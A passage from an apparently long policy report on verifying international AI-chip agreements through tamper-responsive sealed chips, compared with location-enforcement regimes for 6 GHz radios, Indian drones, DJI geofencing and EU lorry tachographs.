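Inspectors would find a broken seal too late to enforce a promise about the next twelve months. A government that has decided to break its promise openly does not care what they find, as long as the chips still compute. Petrie and Aarne conclude that such promises require a tamper response that permanently disables the chip before anyone can get past the guarantee processor. Wiping the signing key is not enough, because a chip without a key can't sign false statements but may still be able to train a model.

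They describe several ways to disable the chip. Charged capacitors, which engineers could add to existing hardware, could send a destructive voltage through it. One-time switches spread throughout the chip would be highly effective, but the manufacturer has to include them in the design. A more experimental option is nanothermite, which would burn critical parts of the chip when triggered. A battery would keep the sensors working after the owner unplugs the machine.

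The enclosure also has to let out up to 1,200 watts of heat from an NVIDIA B200, so it needs openings or pipes, which an attacker might use. Repairs are another problem. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 chips, during which there were 466 interruptions in 54 days. Meta traced 78% of the unexpected interruptions to hardware faults. Sealing spare chips into each box would help, but owners would have to pay for them.

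In April 2025, only four products held the top grade in the US certification scheme for tamper-responsive casings, and all were security modules rather than AI chips. Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat even the best current casing, at a cost per chip that is hard to estimate. That cost is crucial in the two-state case, because a government that wants to free 100,000 chips from the rules by physical tampering has to pay it for each chip, while one that wants to steal a model may need to open only one.

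### Convincing a sceptic before the chips are in use

Suppose A designs the sealed chips and B has to trust them. A could publish the guarantee processor's design and software, and B's engineers could compare them with physical scans of randomly chosen chips. But a published design may contain a deliberate weakness. Aarne and Petrie mention the suspicion that the US National Security Agency planted one in Dual_EC_DRBG, a published encryption standard. They suggest that the designers justify every choice to the other side, or that both sides design the system together. This is especially important for the enclosure, because physical security is a less established science than cryptography.

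If A and B cannot cooperate that closely, each could supply its own guarantee processor. The device would lock unless both processors produced the same output, so each state would have to trust only its own processor, the enclosure, and the mechanism that compares the outputs. Aarne and Petrie suggest that this might raise the extra cost from, say, 5% to 10%. However, either state could disable the other's chips by making its own processor produce a different output.

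B also needs to know that the factory built what the design describes. Aarne and Petrie propose placing inspectors from each bloc in the factories, sending the processors to independent testers, and examining one in every thousand finished devices in detail. By the same arithmetic as for the audits in Johor, the chance of picking at least one doctored device is 63% if there are 1,000 of them, but less than 10% if there are 100. Sampling is therefore much better at catching large-scale evasion of the rules than at preventing the theft of one model. The inspectors would also distribute the devices to buyers at random, so a state that had doctored a batch could not be sure of getting it back.

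After delivery, inspectors would pick devices at random from a register and check them for tampering. Devices could also log every power loss, and owners would have to explain each one. This would make it harder to switch off a chip and tamper with its casing unnoticed.

### Who may change the rule

The guarantee processor accepts new software only if at least *k* of *n* named parties have signed it. If the parties are three states and *k* = 2, no single state can loosen the rule for itself or impose a stricter one on the others. If all three must sign, any one of them can block an update.

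Owners might ignore an update that restricts them, so Aarne and Petrie would give each version a limited life, for example three months, after which the chip locks or falls back to its baseline. But if every new version needs all the signatures, one state can stop everybody's chips by refusing to sign. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let some of the signatories extend the current version's life.

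Extensions create a new way to cheat. Suppose three states agree on a stricter rule, and one of them secretly signs an extension of the old version for its own chips. If one signature is enough, those chips can keep following the old rule. Requiring two signatures prevents this, but then two states can threaten to let the third state's chips lock. Aarne and Petrie also suggest that chips report which version they run, and that each state keep its signing key in a sealed device that numbers every signature. The numbering could prevent a state from secretly approving two conflicting versions, although they leave the details to future research.

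Dalrymple's original plan also limited what any future update could contain, so governments could never add a requirement for chips to report back to them. Petrie and colleagues concluded that this was probably infeasible, at least in early versions. Someone would have to define terms such as "backdoor" precisely enough for a machine to test, and the software enforcing those definitions would have to be right from the start because nobody could update it. Without such limits, the signatories can change any rule if they agree to.

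### Chips outside the scheme

A state can avoid all these controls by using chips without the device. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) warns that older chips would keep running for years with few or no guarantees, and treats flexHEG as one layer of protection among several. Aarne and Petrie would start with a census of existing AI chips and add the device to some of them. They would probably exempt gaming chips, reasoning that inspectors or intelligence agencies would notice anyone buying enough of them to matter.

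A government could also report some of its sealed chips as lost and move them to a secret data centre. Under an agreement based only on verification, the other side could not tell whether they were really lost. Expiring licences would help, because a missing chip stops working when its licence runs out, unless somebody has defeated the device. The other side would still want proof that nobody had issued a renewal, which would probably require evidence from every device that holds the signing key.

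### Timing, prototypes and rival designs

Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to build the hardware into all leading AI chips. The new generation would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to make the old one uncompetitive for developing the most advanced AI. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from when the manufacturer starts. If work began in December 2026, sealed chips would become dominant between the second half of 2030 and late 2034. The original goal was large-scale use by 2027.

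Adding the device to existing hardware would be faster. The most promising part to replace is the network card, which already handles the traffic between a server and the rest of the data centre. Petrie and Aarne expect this, or a firmware update, to take two to four years if the integration is straightforward. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, thought engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years, before fitting it to existing chips. An added part is somewhat less secure because an attacker can separate it from the chip more easily.

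Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures a chip's power use in detail. These measurements are hard to fake without altering the hardware and can help identify the kind of work the chip is doing. They are useful for verification, but the prototype doesn't test whether an enclosure can keep out a state attacker or whether a guarantee processor can block a forbidden job.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* objects that the guarantee processor is a single point of failure, even though one processor is easier to protect than several. It proposes reserving the sealed design for international agreements and using the activity counters already in today's chips for domestic regulation, where cloud companies cooperate. This division seems sensible because a regulator that can send inspectors at any time has less need for a chip secured against its owner.

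*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes taking fingerprints of all the data entering and leaving a group of AI chips, without needing a processor that both sides trust. The method uses reprogrammable chips, whose circuits the user sets after manufacture, so a saboteur in the factory can't know in advance which circuit to attack. A group of 100,000 AI chips answering users at full speed would send out about 40 gigabytes a second, which is large but not prohibitive. Fingerprints would help B check A's account of past work, but they would not stop a chip that had moved.

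States willing to admit inspectors could start verification without this hardware. Scher and Thiergart argue that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately, and that more access can often make up for missing technology. FlexHEG is more useful to states that want to keep inspectors away from their work, or that need a promise about the future.

Companies may pay for part of the development to protect their own models from theft. Petrie and colleagues expected much of the demand to come from developers with this aim. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) now calls for AI chips that run only signed code and protect a model even when someone physically attacks the hardware. But a company that buys such chips to prevent theft can sign the code itself. To bind the company, the chips would have to require another party's signature as well.

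## Radio transmitters that ask a database what they may do at their location

For more than a decade, some American radio transmitters have followed a rule that lets them use certain frequencies only where they will not interfere with a licensed user. They query an online database to find out where that is. Sealed AI chips that work only inside a permitted area would follow a similar rule, but they are still years away.

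The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US radio regulator, applies this arrangement to two groups of devices. The older group transmits in "white spaces", television channels that no station uses in a particular area. The newer group is standard-power Wi-Fi in the 6 GHz band, a band shared with microwave links that utilities and phone companies use to send data between fixed points. A standard-power access point (the box that provides a Wi-Fi network) may transmit at up to 4 watts, indoors or outdoors. Ordinary indoor equipment in this band is limited to 1 watt and does not need the database.

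### The daily request

*Unlicensed National Information Infrastructure Devices*, part of the online edition of US federal regulations (eCFR), contains the 6 GHz procedure. Suppose a hotel in Denver puts a standard-power access point on its roof.

1. The access point works out its coordinates and an uncertainty in metres, at a confidence level of 95%.
2. It sends both to an approved database, with its antenna height, its serial number and its FCC ID, a code that identifies the certified model.
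3. The database checks that the FCC ID is on the FCC's list of approved models.
4. It calculates which frequencies the access point could use at that spot without disturbing a licensed receiver.
5. It returns a list of frequencies with a maximum power for each, perhaps 4 watts on some and half a watt on others.
6. The access point transmits within those limits and asks again at least once a day.

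If the hotel's last successful request was at 9 a.m. on Monday and all its attempts on Tuesday fail, the access point may keep operating until 11:59 p.m. on Wednesday, 63 hours after the last answer. The longest gap is just under three days, about as long as the lease for an offline server in the earlier example. The gap is less risky here because a thief would normally have to unplug the access point to move it, and it must report its location again when it comes back on.

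According to *Automatic Frequency Coordination*, a support page from Cisco's Meraki brand, indoor access points that miss the deadline drop to the lower power that needs no permission, while outdoor ones shut down their 6 GHz radio. The indoor fallback is a working example of the baseline that Petrie and colleagues want for sealed chips.

The FCC can also instruct database operators to stop standard-power access points throughout a designated area. This is a remote off-switch that applies to places rather than to individual owners. Operators are not allowed to discriminate between devices, and there are several operators, so an owner whom one treats unfairly can try another, but neither safeguard protects an owner against the FCC itself.

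### How the database reaches its answer

The database starts from the FCC's licensing records and estimates how strong the access point's signal would be at each microwave receiver. It uses a simple formula for distances up to 30 metres, a model of typical surroundings up to a kilometre, and a terrain model with an allowance for buildings and trees beyond that. It forbids a frequency if the interference would exceed a quarter of a receiver's own background noise.

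Radio telescopes get a simpler rule for one part of the band. The access point must stay at least *d* kilometres away, where

*d* = 4.12 × (√*h*₁ + √*h*₂)

and *h*₁ and *h*₂ are the heights in metres of the access point and the telescope's antenna. For a 25-metre telescope, an access point 10 metres up must keep about 34 km away, and one 40 metres up must keep about 47 km away. A false height can therefore be as useful to a cheat as false coordinates. The requirement to determine location automatically covers the coordinates and their uncertainty, but does not mention height.

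### What the FCC wants to see before sale

Every model needs a certificate before it goes on sale. The manufacturer must show how accurately the device finds its location and that the uncertainty it reports is correct. If the coordinates come from a separate receiver, such as one on the roof serving an access point in the basement, the uncertainty must include the distance between the receiver and the device. The regulation does not specify how to test any of this.

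The manufacturer must also prevent outsiders from reprogramming the device to use other frequencies or more power, and describe its method in the application. Electronic signatures on software are one accepted method. The device must communicate only with databases that the FCC has approved.

Database operators need separate approval. The FCC cleared the first seven systems for commercial use, including those from Qualcomm, Sony and Broadcom (*OET Announces Approval of Seven 6 GHz Band Automated Frequency Coordination Systems*, 2024). It based its conditional approval on laboratory tests and a public trial, according to the law firm summary *FCC Approves Certain 6 GHz AFC Systems* (tlp.law, 2024). Each operator has a five-year term, which the FCC can renew.

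These trials can show that a database calculates correctly, but its answer will still be wrong if the coordinates are wrong. This problem had already occurred with the white-space databases.

### The broadcasters look up the addresses

Until 2019, a "professional installer" could type in the coordinates of a white-space device that stayed in one place, so the device did not have to find its own location. The FCC never set qualifications for this job, and at least one manufacturer put its professional installer's manual online for anyone to use.

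White-space registrations were public, so the National Association of Broadcasters (NAB), the television stations' trade body, could check them. Its engineer Bruce Franca, a former head of the FCC's engineering office, went through the registrations on eleven dates between May 2014 and March 2015. When coordinates looked odd, he entered them into online maps to see whether a transmitter could reasonably be there.

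NAB's *Emergency Motion for Suspension of Operations and Petition for Rulemaking* (2015) reports that at various points more than a third of the fixed devices had plainly inaccurate locations, which would be more than 180 of the about 550 registered. One was listed near Quito, Ecuador, and another in the Atlantic, about 500 miles off Cameroon. More than 20 were listed at the same water tower in Peru, Indiana, all supposedly two metres above the ground. Owners' details were also unreliable, with contacts including "John Doe". One device had an FCC ID that the FCC itself used for testing software.

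The databases also listed different numbers of devices, although their operators were supposed to synchronise records every day. On 10 March 2015, those run by Google and Spectrum Bridge listed 558 fixed devices, while iConnectiv's listed 621.

Franca's method could find only implausible locations. It would not have caught an installer who typed in a real building in the next county. Installers had a reason to do this, because a false location can give a device access to channels that are occupied locally. The error could also spread, since some portable devices got their list of channels from a fixed device nearby.

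The industry replied that most of the strange entries were not radios. *Reply of the National Association of Broadcasters to Oppositions to Its Petition* (2015) quotes Google as calling them "likely test entries" and Microsoft as saying they "likely are not errors at all". An association of wireless internet providers suggested that many devices at one address might indicate a factory or test site. Telecompetitor reports that an industry alliance also argued that nobody had shown any interference or harm to a broadcaster.

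The explanation is probably right for some entries. More than 80 had "Meld test" as the contact, and Meld Technology made white-space devices. But NAB pointed out that even the operators could only guess. A database that cannot distinguish tests from real transmitters is of little use to an auditor, regardless of which kind of entry is more common. The lack of interference also proves little, because so few devices were in use and a viewer who loses a channel is more likely to switch to another than to look for the cause.

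The FCC had the operators delete more than 60 registrations, over 10% of the total. Two months after the complaint, NAB found a device registered in the middle of Lake Michigan and a new registration under the name "John Doe" in a field on the Kansas-Oklahoma border.

### From typed coordinates to automatic ones

NAB wanted every device to find its own location. Manufacturers first objected that this would add about $50 to each unit, or 1% to 5% of the $1,000 to $5,000 price, and cost each of them at least $125,000 in redesign. By July 2015, the makers of roughly 95% of the devices in use had joined NAB in proposing the change, according to *Comments of the National Association of Broadcasters*. By then, the FCC's own review had found "numerous instances" of questionable locations.

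The FCC's *Unlicensed White Space Devices* (2019) abolished the installer option. New models of fixed device must contain a location function such as GPS, send the coordinates to the database themselves, and recheck them at least once a day while operating. A device that has moved more than 50 metres must register again.

The FCC did not adopt several measures that NAB had requested. Operators do not have to confirm e-mail addresses or phone numbers, which the FCC considered too burdensome. Owners may keep using old devices indefinitely, even though most of those in operation had no location function when the FCC's *Unlicensed White Space Devices* (2016) first proposed the change. Installers may still enter the antenna height by hand, because GPS measures height less accurately than position. NAB's figures suggest that the height seldom matters, since the same channels were available at 10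 metres as at 30 in 35 of 40 cities. In Detroit, however, nine channels were available at 10 metres and only four at 30, so an installer there could gain five channels by entering the lower height for a 30-metre antenna.

A device deep inside a building may get its coordinates from an outside receiver, by cable or by radio. NAB opposed the radio link because someone could retransmit the signal and make the reported location wrong by tens of miles. The FCC requires a secure connection to an approved receiver. This identifies the receiver that supplied the coordinates but does not limit how far away it is, so the same relay attack is possible here as in the location checks on AI chips.

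### A certified model and the unit on the roof

The devices behind the false entries could have been fully certified. The rules allowed coordinates to be typed in, so a device that met every requirement could still pass on coordinates that placed it in the Atlantic.

The certificate provides more assurance when the device finds its location automatically. It gives the FCC reason to believe that an unaltered unit of the Denver hotel's model can find its position to within the stated uncertainty, will obey the database and will resist reprogramming. But it does not show whether someone has altered the hotel's unit, whether its receiver is faulty, or whether the satellite signal it receives is genuine. Remote attestation could show whether a particular unit has been altered, but the 6 GHz rules do not require it. The FCC ID cannot show this, because every unit of a model has the same ID and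 a counterfeit could send it too.

Certification also depends on what the manufacturer submits. *FCC rebuffs TP-Link again as it attempts to sell Wi-Fi 8 gear* (Hill, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the FCC alleged that TP-Link routers had inaccurate documentation and excessive power levels. The allegations concern power rather than location, but an inaccurate application could also misdescribe a location function.

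The change still made cheating harder. Previously, the cost *C* of a false location was the effort of typing a different number. Now a cheat has to alter the device or imitate the satellite signal. A smuggler of AI chips could easily afford this, but it would probably deter someone who only wants a few more channels.

Even when a device reports its true location, the record doesn't show which channels and power it actually used. NAB asked the FCC to make white-space devices report this, but the FCC refused and relied on certification to ensure that devices obey. An auditor can see where a device claimed to be and what the database could have allowed, but has to measure the device's signal to know what it did. The auditor can take that measurement from outside the building, which isn't possible for a training run on a chip.

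Licensed users can sometimes check the operators too. NAB later found errors in a white-space database run by the British company Nominet and asked the FCC to withdraw its approval. Nominet blamed difficulties in importing the FCC's data and corrected the errors at once, so the FCC let it continue, according to Next TV's *FCC Denies NAB Petition to Revoke White Spaces Certification*. The 6 GHz rules make this kind of outside audit harder, because operators must keep registrations in a secure database and have no duty to publish them.

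### Devices that carry the map with them

In January 2026 the FCC approved a third arrangement, for small portable devices such as smartwatches and augmented-reality glasses. The FCC's *Unlicensed Use of the 6 GHz Band* (2026) calls them geofenced variable-power devices. They may transmit at up to about 250 milliwatts, ten times the limit for similar devices without geofencing.

A moving device cannot wait for a new answer at every step, so it downloads a map of forbidden zones for the area and compares its own position with the map. It has to download a new map at least once a day, with the same grace period as a standard-power access point. When any part of its uncertainty region enters a zone where a frequency is forbidden, it must stop using that frequency within one second. A watch that can measure its position to within 30 metres therefore has to react when it comes within 30 metres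 of the zone's edge.

The device never has to share its exact coordinates, which helps the wearer's privacy but leaves the database with no location record to audit. The evidence before sale is also weaker. The maker of a standard-power access point has to demonstrate its accuracy, while the maker of a geofenced device only has to describe the method and its accuracy in an "attestation", which is just the company's statement, as in the Chip Security Act.

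Apple, Broadcom and other supporters cited a simulation with the country's 97,888 microwave links in the band. In it, a device at 125 milliwatts had a 0.00059% chance of pushing a link over the interference limit, even without geofencing. AT&T objected that the simulations were unfiled and untested, and the American Petroleum Institute wanted more field data, which it expected would take at least two years to collect. The FCC then allowed twice the simulated power, reasoning that the links would be equally safe because the forbidden zones grow with the power. This follows only if devices know where they are, so the weaker evidence of location accuracy is harder to justify.

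The rules took effect on 27 April 2026, though it is unclear whether any geofenced devices are on sale yet. Evergy, an electricity company, warned that if interference occurred, its engineers might be unable to identify the device responsible. A standard-power access point registers its coordinates and serial number with a database, but a geofenced device may register with only its model name, and its wearer may have walked away by the time an engineer arrives.

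## Drones that need a signed permission to take off

A standard-power Wi-Fi access point has to query a database to find out which frequencies it may use. India designed a stricter system for drones, called "No Permission, No Takeoff" (NPNT), in which the motors stay off until the drone holds a signed permission for that place and time. The Chinese manufacturer DJI instead put a map of forbidden zones in its drones and programmed them not to enter those zones. India stopped requiring NPNT in 2021, and DJI removed its block in the United States in January 2025.

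### From flight plan to take-off

India's aviation regulator, the Directorate General of Civil Aviation (DGCA), introduced NPNT in *Requirements for Operation of Civil Remotely Piloted Aircraft System (RPAS)* (2018), which took effect that December. To register most drones, owners needed a certificate from the manufacturer that the drone complied with NPNT. Operators then had to get permission for each flight through a government website, Digital Sky. The main exception was for drones of up to 250 grams that stayed below 50 feet, either indoors or outside controlled airspace.

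The academic paper *Privaros* (2020) describes how the regulator's server reviews a flight path and signs a permission. *NPNT Test Tool*, a manual from the Quality Council of India (QCI), which runs the certification scheme for drones, gives the file formats and the tests. Together they describe a flight like this:

1. The drone's flight module, the part that controls take-off and keeps the log, holds a private key. The authorities have the matching public key.
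2. The operator submits a flight plan to Digital Sky with an area, a maximum height, and a start and end time.
3. Digital Sky signs a permission that contains these limits and identifies the drone and the operator.
4. The operator loads the permission into the drone.
5. The flight module checks the signature, the two identities, the time and its own position. If everything matches, the motors can start.
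6. After landing, the module signs a log of the flight, which an auditor can compare with the permission.

Because the permission is a signed file, the drone can check it without an internet connection. In QCI's test, the drone receives one valid permission and several with faults, such as an invalid signature, another drone's identity or an area somewhere else. The drone has to refuse the faulty ones and report the right error. But the test tool can't observe the drone, so the tester fills in a web form to say whether the motors armed.

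NPNT enforces its location rule only before takeoff. Once in the air, the drone can leave its permitted area or stay up past its end time, and the flight module only records the breach, once a second. QCI's test requires the tester to fly out of the area and back, and the log must then contain breach entries, so a drone that stopped at the boundary would apparently fail. Letting a late drone keep flying is sensible, since one that cut its motors at the deadline would fall and could hit someone. DGCA separately required a geofencing capability in 2018, but only for drones in controlled airspace.

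### Auditing one flight

QCI's manual includes a sample permission and the log of a test flight near Mumbai on 8 July 2021. The permission covers a four-sided plot of about 140 by 95 metres and allows up to ten take-offs in eight hours, with a height limit of 200 feet. It is dated ten days after the flight, but its boundary fits the log, so the two can serve as an example if we ignore the dates.

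| Time (UTC) | Log entry | Position relative to the plot |
|---|---|---|
| 11:29:41 | Take-off | Inside |
| 11:31:19 to 11:31:33 | 15 boundary breaches, one per second | Up to about 8 metres outside |
| 11:33:05 | Landing | Inside |

The auditor first checks the log's signature with the drone's public key, then finds the permission identified in the log, checks Digital Sky's signature on it and compares the two files. The 15 breach entries are all for positions west of the plot. Their greatest height, 59.5 metres, is just under the limit of 200 feet, or 61 metres. QCI specifies feet and UTC for permissions, but metres and Indian time, which is five and a half hours ahead of UTC, for logs. An auditor who doesn't convert between them could find breaches that never happened.

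Eight metres is also not much more than the error of an ordinary satellite reading. The log has no field for accuracy, so the auditor cannot tell from the log alone whether this drone left the plot. A 6 GHz access point, by contrast, has to report its uncertainty.

If the operator deletes the 15 entries, only the take-off and landing remain, as in QCI's sample log of a flight without breaches. But the edited log no longer matches its signature, so the auditor rejects it. An operator who had extracted the drone's private key could sign the edited log. Because NPNT links the logs in a hash chain, the next flight's log would still expose the change unless the operator rewrote that one too.

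The chain can also reveal a missing log. If the drone makes three flights and the operator withholds the second log, the hash in the third won't match any log the auditor has. The operator could more safely withhold the third log, because no other log refers to it until the drone flies again. The auditor could look for permissions without logs, but these don't prove that a log is missing, because some approved flights never take place. A permission for ten take-offs also doesn't show how many the operator used.

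A broken link may be the result of a programming mistake rather than cheating. QCI's sample error report shows a much longer string where the tool requires the previous log's 64-character hash. In the sample logs, the drone had put the previous log's signature in the field meant for that log's hash, and the same mistake probably explains the error. Either value would link the logs, but the tool accepts only the hash.

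Flights without breaches are harder to audit. QCI's sample covers two minutes with one entry at each end, and it does not show where the drone was in between. An auditor can conclude only that the flight module did not record a breach.

### How far to trust the flight module

The value of that conclusion depends on how well the module protects its key and software. *Flight Module Compliance Levels* (2026), a certification document from the Automotive Research Association of India (ARAI), distinguishes two levels. At Level 0, the minimum, ordinary software on the drone does the signing, and the provider must make sure that nobody can "easily" obtain the key or insert false logs. At Level 1, the signing happens in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the processor that the drone's other software and its users cannot reach.

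That minimum is low for a drone whose owner may want to cheat, since the owner has plenty of time alone with it. ARAI also calls for automatic checks that nobody has changed the certified firmware or hardware. At Level 0 these checks run on the host system, so an owner who can modify that system may be able to disable them.

Little security research has been published on NPNT, but some of its weaknesses are known from other devices. A drone beside an airport could pass the location check for a field 50 kilometres away if it received a false satellite signal. The 2018 requirements included a "tamper/spoofing proof" tracking system, and an ordinary satellite receiver does not meet that standard. An operator can also avoid the check by fitting a different flight controller, much as a machine-tool owner might replace the control system. The Week's *India's drone ambitions need hard standards,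 not just fast growth* (2026) criticises India more generally for having no mandatory protection against hacking for the drones it is buying in growing numbers.

A more trustworthy module could enforce other rules that depend on location. *Privaros* proposes that campuses, office parks and neighbourhoods upload privacy rules to Digital Sky, which would send them to delivery drones along with the flight approval. A drone might then have to keep its images on board while it crossed a school campus.

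### What happened to the requirement in India

India issued new drone rules in March 2021 that still required NPNT for all but the smallest drones, according to Ikigai Law's *The Unmanned Aircraft System Rules 2021*. The Drone Rules replaced them in August. The government's Press Information Bureau announced that a future notification would make NPNT, tracking beacons and geofencing compulsory, with six months for the industry to comply. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review concluded that drones did not yet need any of these features.

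Narang (2024) found in *Civil Drone Certification and Atmanirbharta Challenges in India* that three years later the government had still not decided whether to require them. A draft law from the Ministry of Civil Aviation (2025) again left the list of mandatory safety features to later notifications. The law firm Bhatt & Joshi Associates nevertheless describes NPNT as a requirement for every drone above 250 grams, which is hard to reconcile with the other accounts unless a notification has appeared recently. ARAI's document, dated May 2026, at least shows that flight modules still play a part in certification.

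Certification has gone slowly. According to Narang, certification bodies had received 360 applications by April 2024, granting 33 and rejecting 257. Digital Sky listed 55 certified models. Certifying a model cost between 1.4 and 4.4 million rupees (roughly $17,000 to $52,000), including consultants' fees. One manufacturer took more than a year and was rejected seven times before it succeeded.

Narang contrasts the 55 certificates with the 21,206 drones that India had registered. Each certificate covers a drone model rather than a single drone, so the two figures can't be used to calculate what share of drones is certified. They are even less informative about NPNT, because Narang describes the certificates as covering performance and safety in general. There seems to be no published count of how many Indian drones cannot take off without permission.

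The incentives to comply are also weak. The August 2021 rules reduced the maximum penalty to 100,000 rupees, about $1,350 at the time, and Narang found no working system for reporting and punishing violations. Both the chance of detection *p* and the penalty *F* in the inequality *G* > *C* + *pF* are therefore small.

Most pilots now rely on a map. It divides India into green, yellow and red zones, and pilots need permission only in the yellow and red ones, according to Mondaq's *The Drone Rules 2021*. Line Producers India's *Drone Filming Permission in India*, a guide for film crews, says pilots must check the map before every flight because the zones can change.

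Delhi's police banned drones around the city's main airport for 60 days from 18 November 2026, after intelligence about possible terrorist attacks (Rediff's *IGI Airport Security Heightened With 60-Day Drone Ban* (2026)). If every drone had NPNT, Digital Sky could enforce such a ban by refusing to sign permissions for the area. Permissions that operators had already loaded would probably stay valid until they expired, because QCI's tests don't check for cancelled permissions. NPNT would do little against terrorists, who could build a drone without a flight module.

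### DJI's block and its removal

DJI's drones compared their satellite position with a map of no-fly zones, warned the pilot near a restricted area and would not fly into it. They did not need permission for each flight. Fortune (2015) reported that DJI would deliver this system to drones in the United States and Europe through a "mandatory" update that December. The mapping company AirMap was helping to add temporary restrictions, such as those over stadiums during matches.

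DJI imposed the block voluntarily. While it lasted, it did more than NPNT at the boundary, because it was designed to stop the drone there and not just record the breach.

On 13 January 2025 DJI replaced its American map with official data from the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and turned its no-fly zones into "Enhanced Warning Zones", where pilots see a warning they can dismiss. heise online's *DJI no longer wants to prevent drone flights in no-fly zones* lists airports, power plants and the White House among the places where DJI's software no longer stops a flight.

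DJI (2025) said the update followed a similar change in Europe in 2024 and fitted the FAA's aims for remote identification, which requires drones to broadcast their identity and location. The company also wanted to help pilots understand the official restrictions and to give them back control, according to Unmanned Airspace's *DJI replaces geofencing datasets with official FAA data*. The change has some merit, because a manufacturer's private map can differ from the law, and a block also stops pilots who have official permission, such as those in a fire brigade, until the manufacturer unlocks their drones.

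Critics replied that some pilots cannot be relied on to obey a warning. The Droning Company's *DJI Removes No-Fly Zones* (2025) pointed to an unauthorised DJI drone that had just collided with a firefighting aircraft over Los Angeles. Newsshooter's *DJI Drone Update Eliminates Geofencing, Allowing to Fly in Restricted Zones Unlawfully* found it surprising that DJI would make unlawful flights easier so soon afterwards. The collision shows that some pilots fly where they should not, but it happened on 9 January, four days before the update, so DJI's old system had not prevented it.

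We lack good evidence on what has happened since. A rise in drone sightings near airports would not settle the question, because the number of drones also changes and an airline pilot who glimpses one can rarely tell who made it.

The episode does show how little anyone could rely on the block. An airport manager who counted on it in December 2024 to keep hobbyists away from the runway would have had no assurance that it would last. DJI had not promised to keep it until any particular date and could remove it through a software update, just as it had introduced it. The block depended on DJI choosing to keep it, so even during the nine years when it worked, it was never a binding commitment like the one two states might place on their sealed AI chips.

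NPNT divides control somewhat better, because a manufacturer writes the drone's software but only Digital Sky can sign permissions. An Indian manufacturer could still issue an update that skipped the check, although it would lose the benefit of its certificate if anyone noticed. The government also had the power to drop the requirement, and it used that power.

### Warnings and broadcasts in Europe and the United States

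Current European and American rules are closer to DJI's warnings than to NPNT. The European Union requires many new drones to have geo-awareness, a function that compares the drone's position with official zone data and alerts the pilot to a possible breach. The function does not have to stop the drone. The United States has no general requirement for geofencing.

Both rely heavily on remote identification. During the flight, a drone broadcasts its identity, its position, and the location of the pilot or the take-off point, and anyone nearby with a suitable radio receiver can pick this up. In the inequality, remote identification raises *p*, because police who receive the broadcast can find the pilot. Unlike NPNT, it does not require the drone to keep a signed log, so a flight that nobody recorded may leave no evidence for an auditor.

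An ordinary broadcast is also easy to forge. The IETF (2024) has drafted message formats that let an observer check, even without an internet connection, whether the registered holder of a drone's identity signed its broadcasts. As with the cloud servers, the signature does not prove the drone's position. But an observer on the ground can independently check the reported position by looking at the drone, which someone auditing an NPNT log months later cannot do.

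## Lorry tachographs that sign a record of where the vehicle has been

India's drones were supposed to sign a log of every flight, but it is unclear how many do. Heavy lorries in the European Union produce signed location records on a much larger scale. Each carries a tachograph, a recorder in the cab that logs how long the driver drives and rests. The newest kind, the smart tachograph, also records the lorry's location at certain moments.

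The tachograph gives inspectors evidence for enforcing rules that depend on place, but it never stops the lorry. The evidence is especially useful for rules on cabotage, which is domestic haulage by a foreign operator. Under EU law, a Polish haulier that delivers goods from Poland to France may then make at most three domestic trips in France within seven days. To enforce this, an inspector must find out when the lorry entered France and what it has carried since. The European Commission's *Questions and Answers on the manual recording of border crossings in tachographs* (2022) gives cabotage enforcement as the main reason for recording border crossings. According to Logistics UK's *Smart Tachograph 2*, the records also help enforce the rules for workers posted abroad.

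### What the recorder stores

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 165/2014* (2014), with later amendments, requires version 2 of the smart tachograph to record the lorry's position:

- where the daily working period starts and ends;
- every time the lorry crosses the border of a member state;
- every time it loads or unloads;
- after every three hours of accumulated driving.

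If there is no satellite signal at that moment, the tachograph records the nearest point where there is one. Version 1 does not record border crossings or loading.

The *TRACE 2 Enforcement Guidance Document on Regulation (EU) No 165/2014* (CORTE, ETF, IRU and SQUARIS Consultants, 2023), a guide for inspectors, lists what a version 2 tachograph stores when a lorry crosses a border: both countries, the position and its accuracy, the time, the odometer reading, and whether the satellite signal was authentic. The position's accuracy is useful to an auditor, and the Indian drone log does not provide it.

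The tachograph records border crossings and the three-hourly positions automatically. It records the position of loading and unloading only after the driver selects the operation in a menu. A driver on an illegal fourth trip has an obvious reason not to select it.

To protect drivers' privacy, the regulation forbids the tachograph from permanently storing any other positions. If a lorry drives for nine hours in one country with no reported deliveries, its record therefore contains about five positions but not the route between them.

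When an inspector or the haulier downloads the data, the tachograph digitally signs the copy, so later changes can be detected. Version 2 also stores border crossings on the driver's smart card, which gives inspectors a second copy to compare. The certificates used to check the signatures all trace back to a single European root key, so a Spanish officer can check a Polish lorry's data without trusting the haulier or asking the Polish authorities.

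### Which vehicles need it

| Vehicles | Version 2 required from |
|---|---|
| Newly registered heavy vehicles | 21 August 2023 |
| Heavy vehicles working abroad with an analogue or older digital tachograph | End of 2024 |
| Heavy vehicles working abroad with version 1 | August 2025 |
| Vans over 2.5 tonnes carrying goods abroad for hire or reward | 1 July 2026 |

Heavy vehicles here are mainly goods vehicles over 3.5 tonnes and vehicles built to carry more than nine people, including the driver, according to the European Commission's *Tachograph*. The Netherlands Enterprise Agency's *Smart Tachograph Type 2 mandatory for vehicles over 2,500 kg* confirms that the van rule is now in force.

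An older lorry that never leaves the country where it is registered may keep its old tachograph. This makes little difference to cabotage enforcement, because a lorry doing cabotage is normally outside that country.

### Certification, workshops and seals

A tachograph model needs three certificates before it goes on sale: one for security, one for its functions, and one for compatibility with other makers' equipment, which a single laboratory under the European Commission tests. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2016/799* (2016), the security certificate follows Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products. A member state then approves the model. As with radio transmitters, this approval covers the design, and the manufacturer must report any later change to the software or hardware.

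After approval, the certification body keeps testing for known weaknesses, but only for those that someone with publicly available knowledge could exploit. Such testing may be enough against a driver who wants an extra hour at the wheel, but it offers less protection against specialists who develop a cheating device and sell it to many hauliers. The regulation bans the sale of such devices, which suggests there is a market for them.

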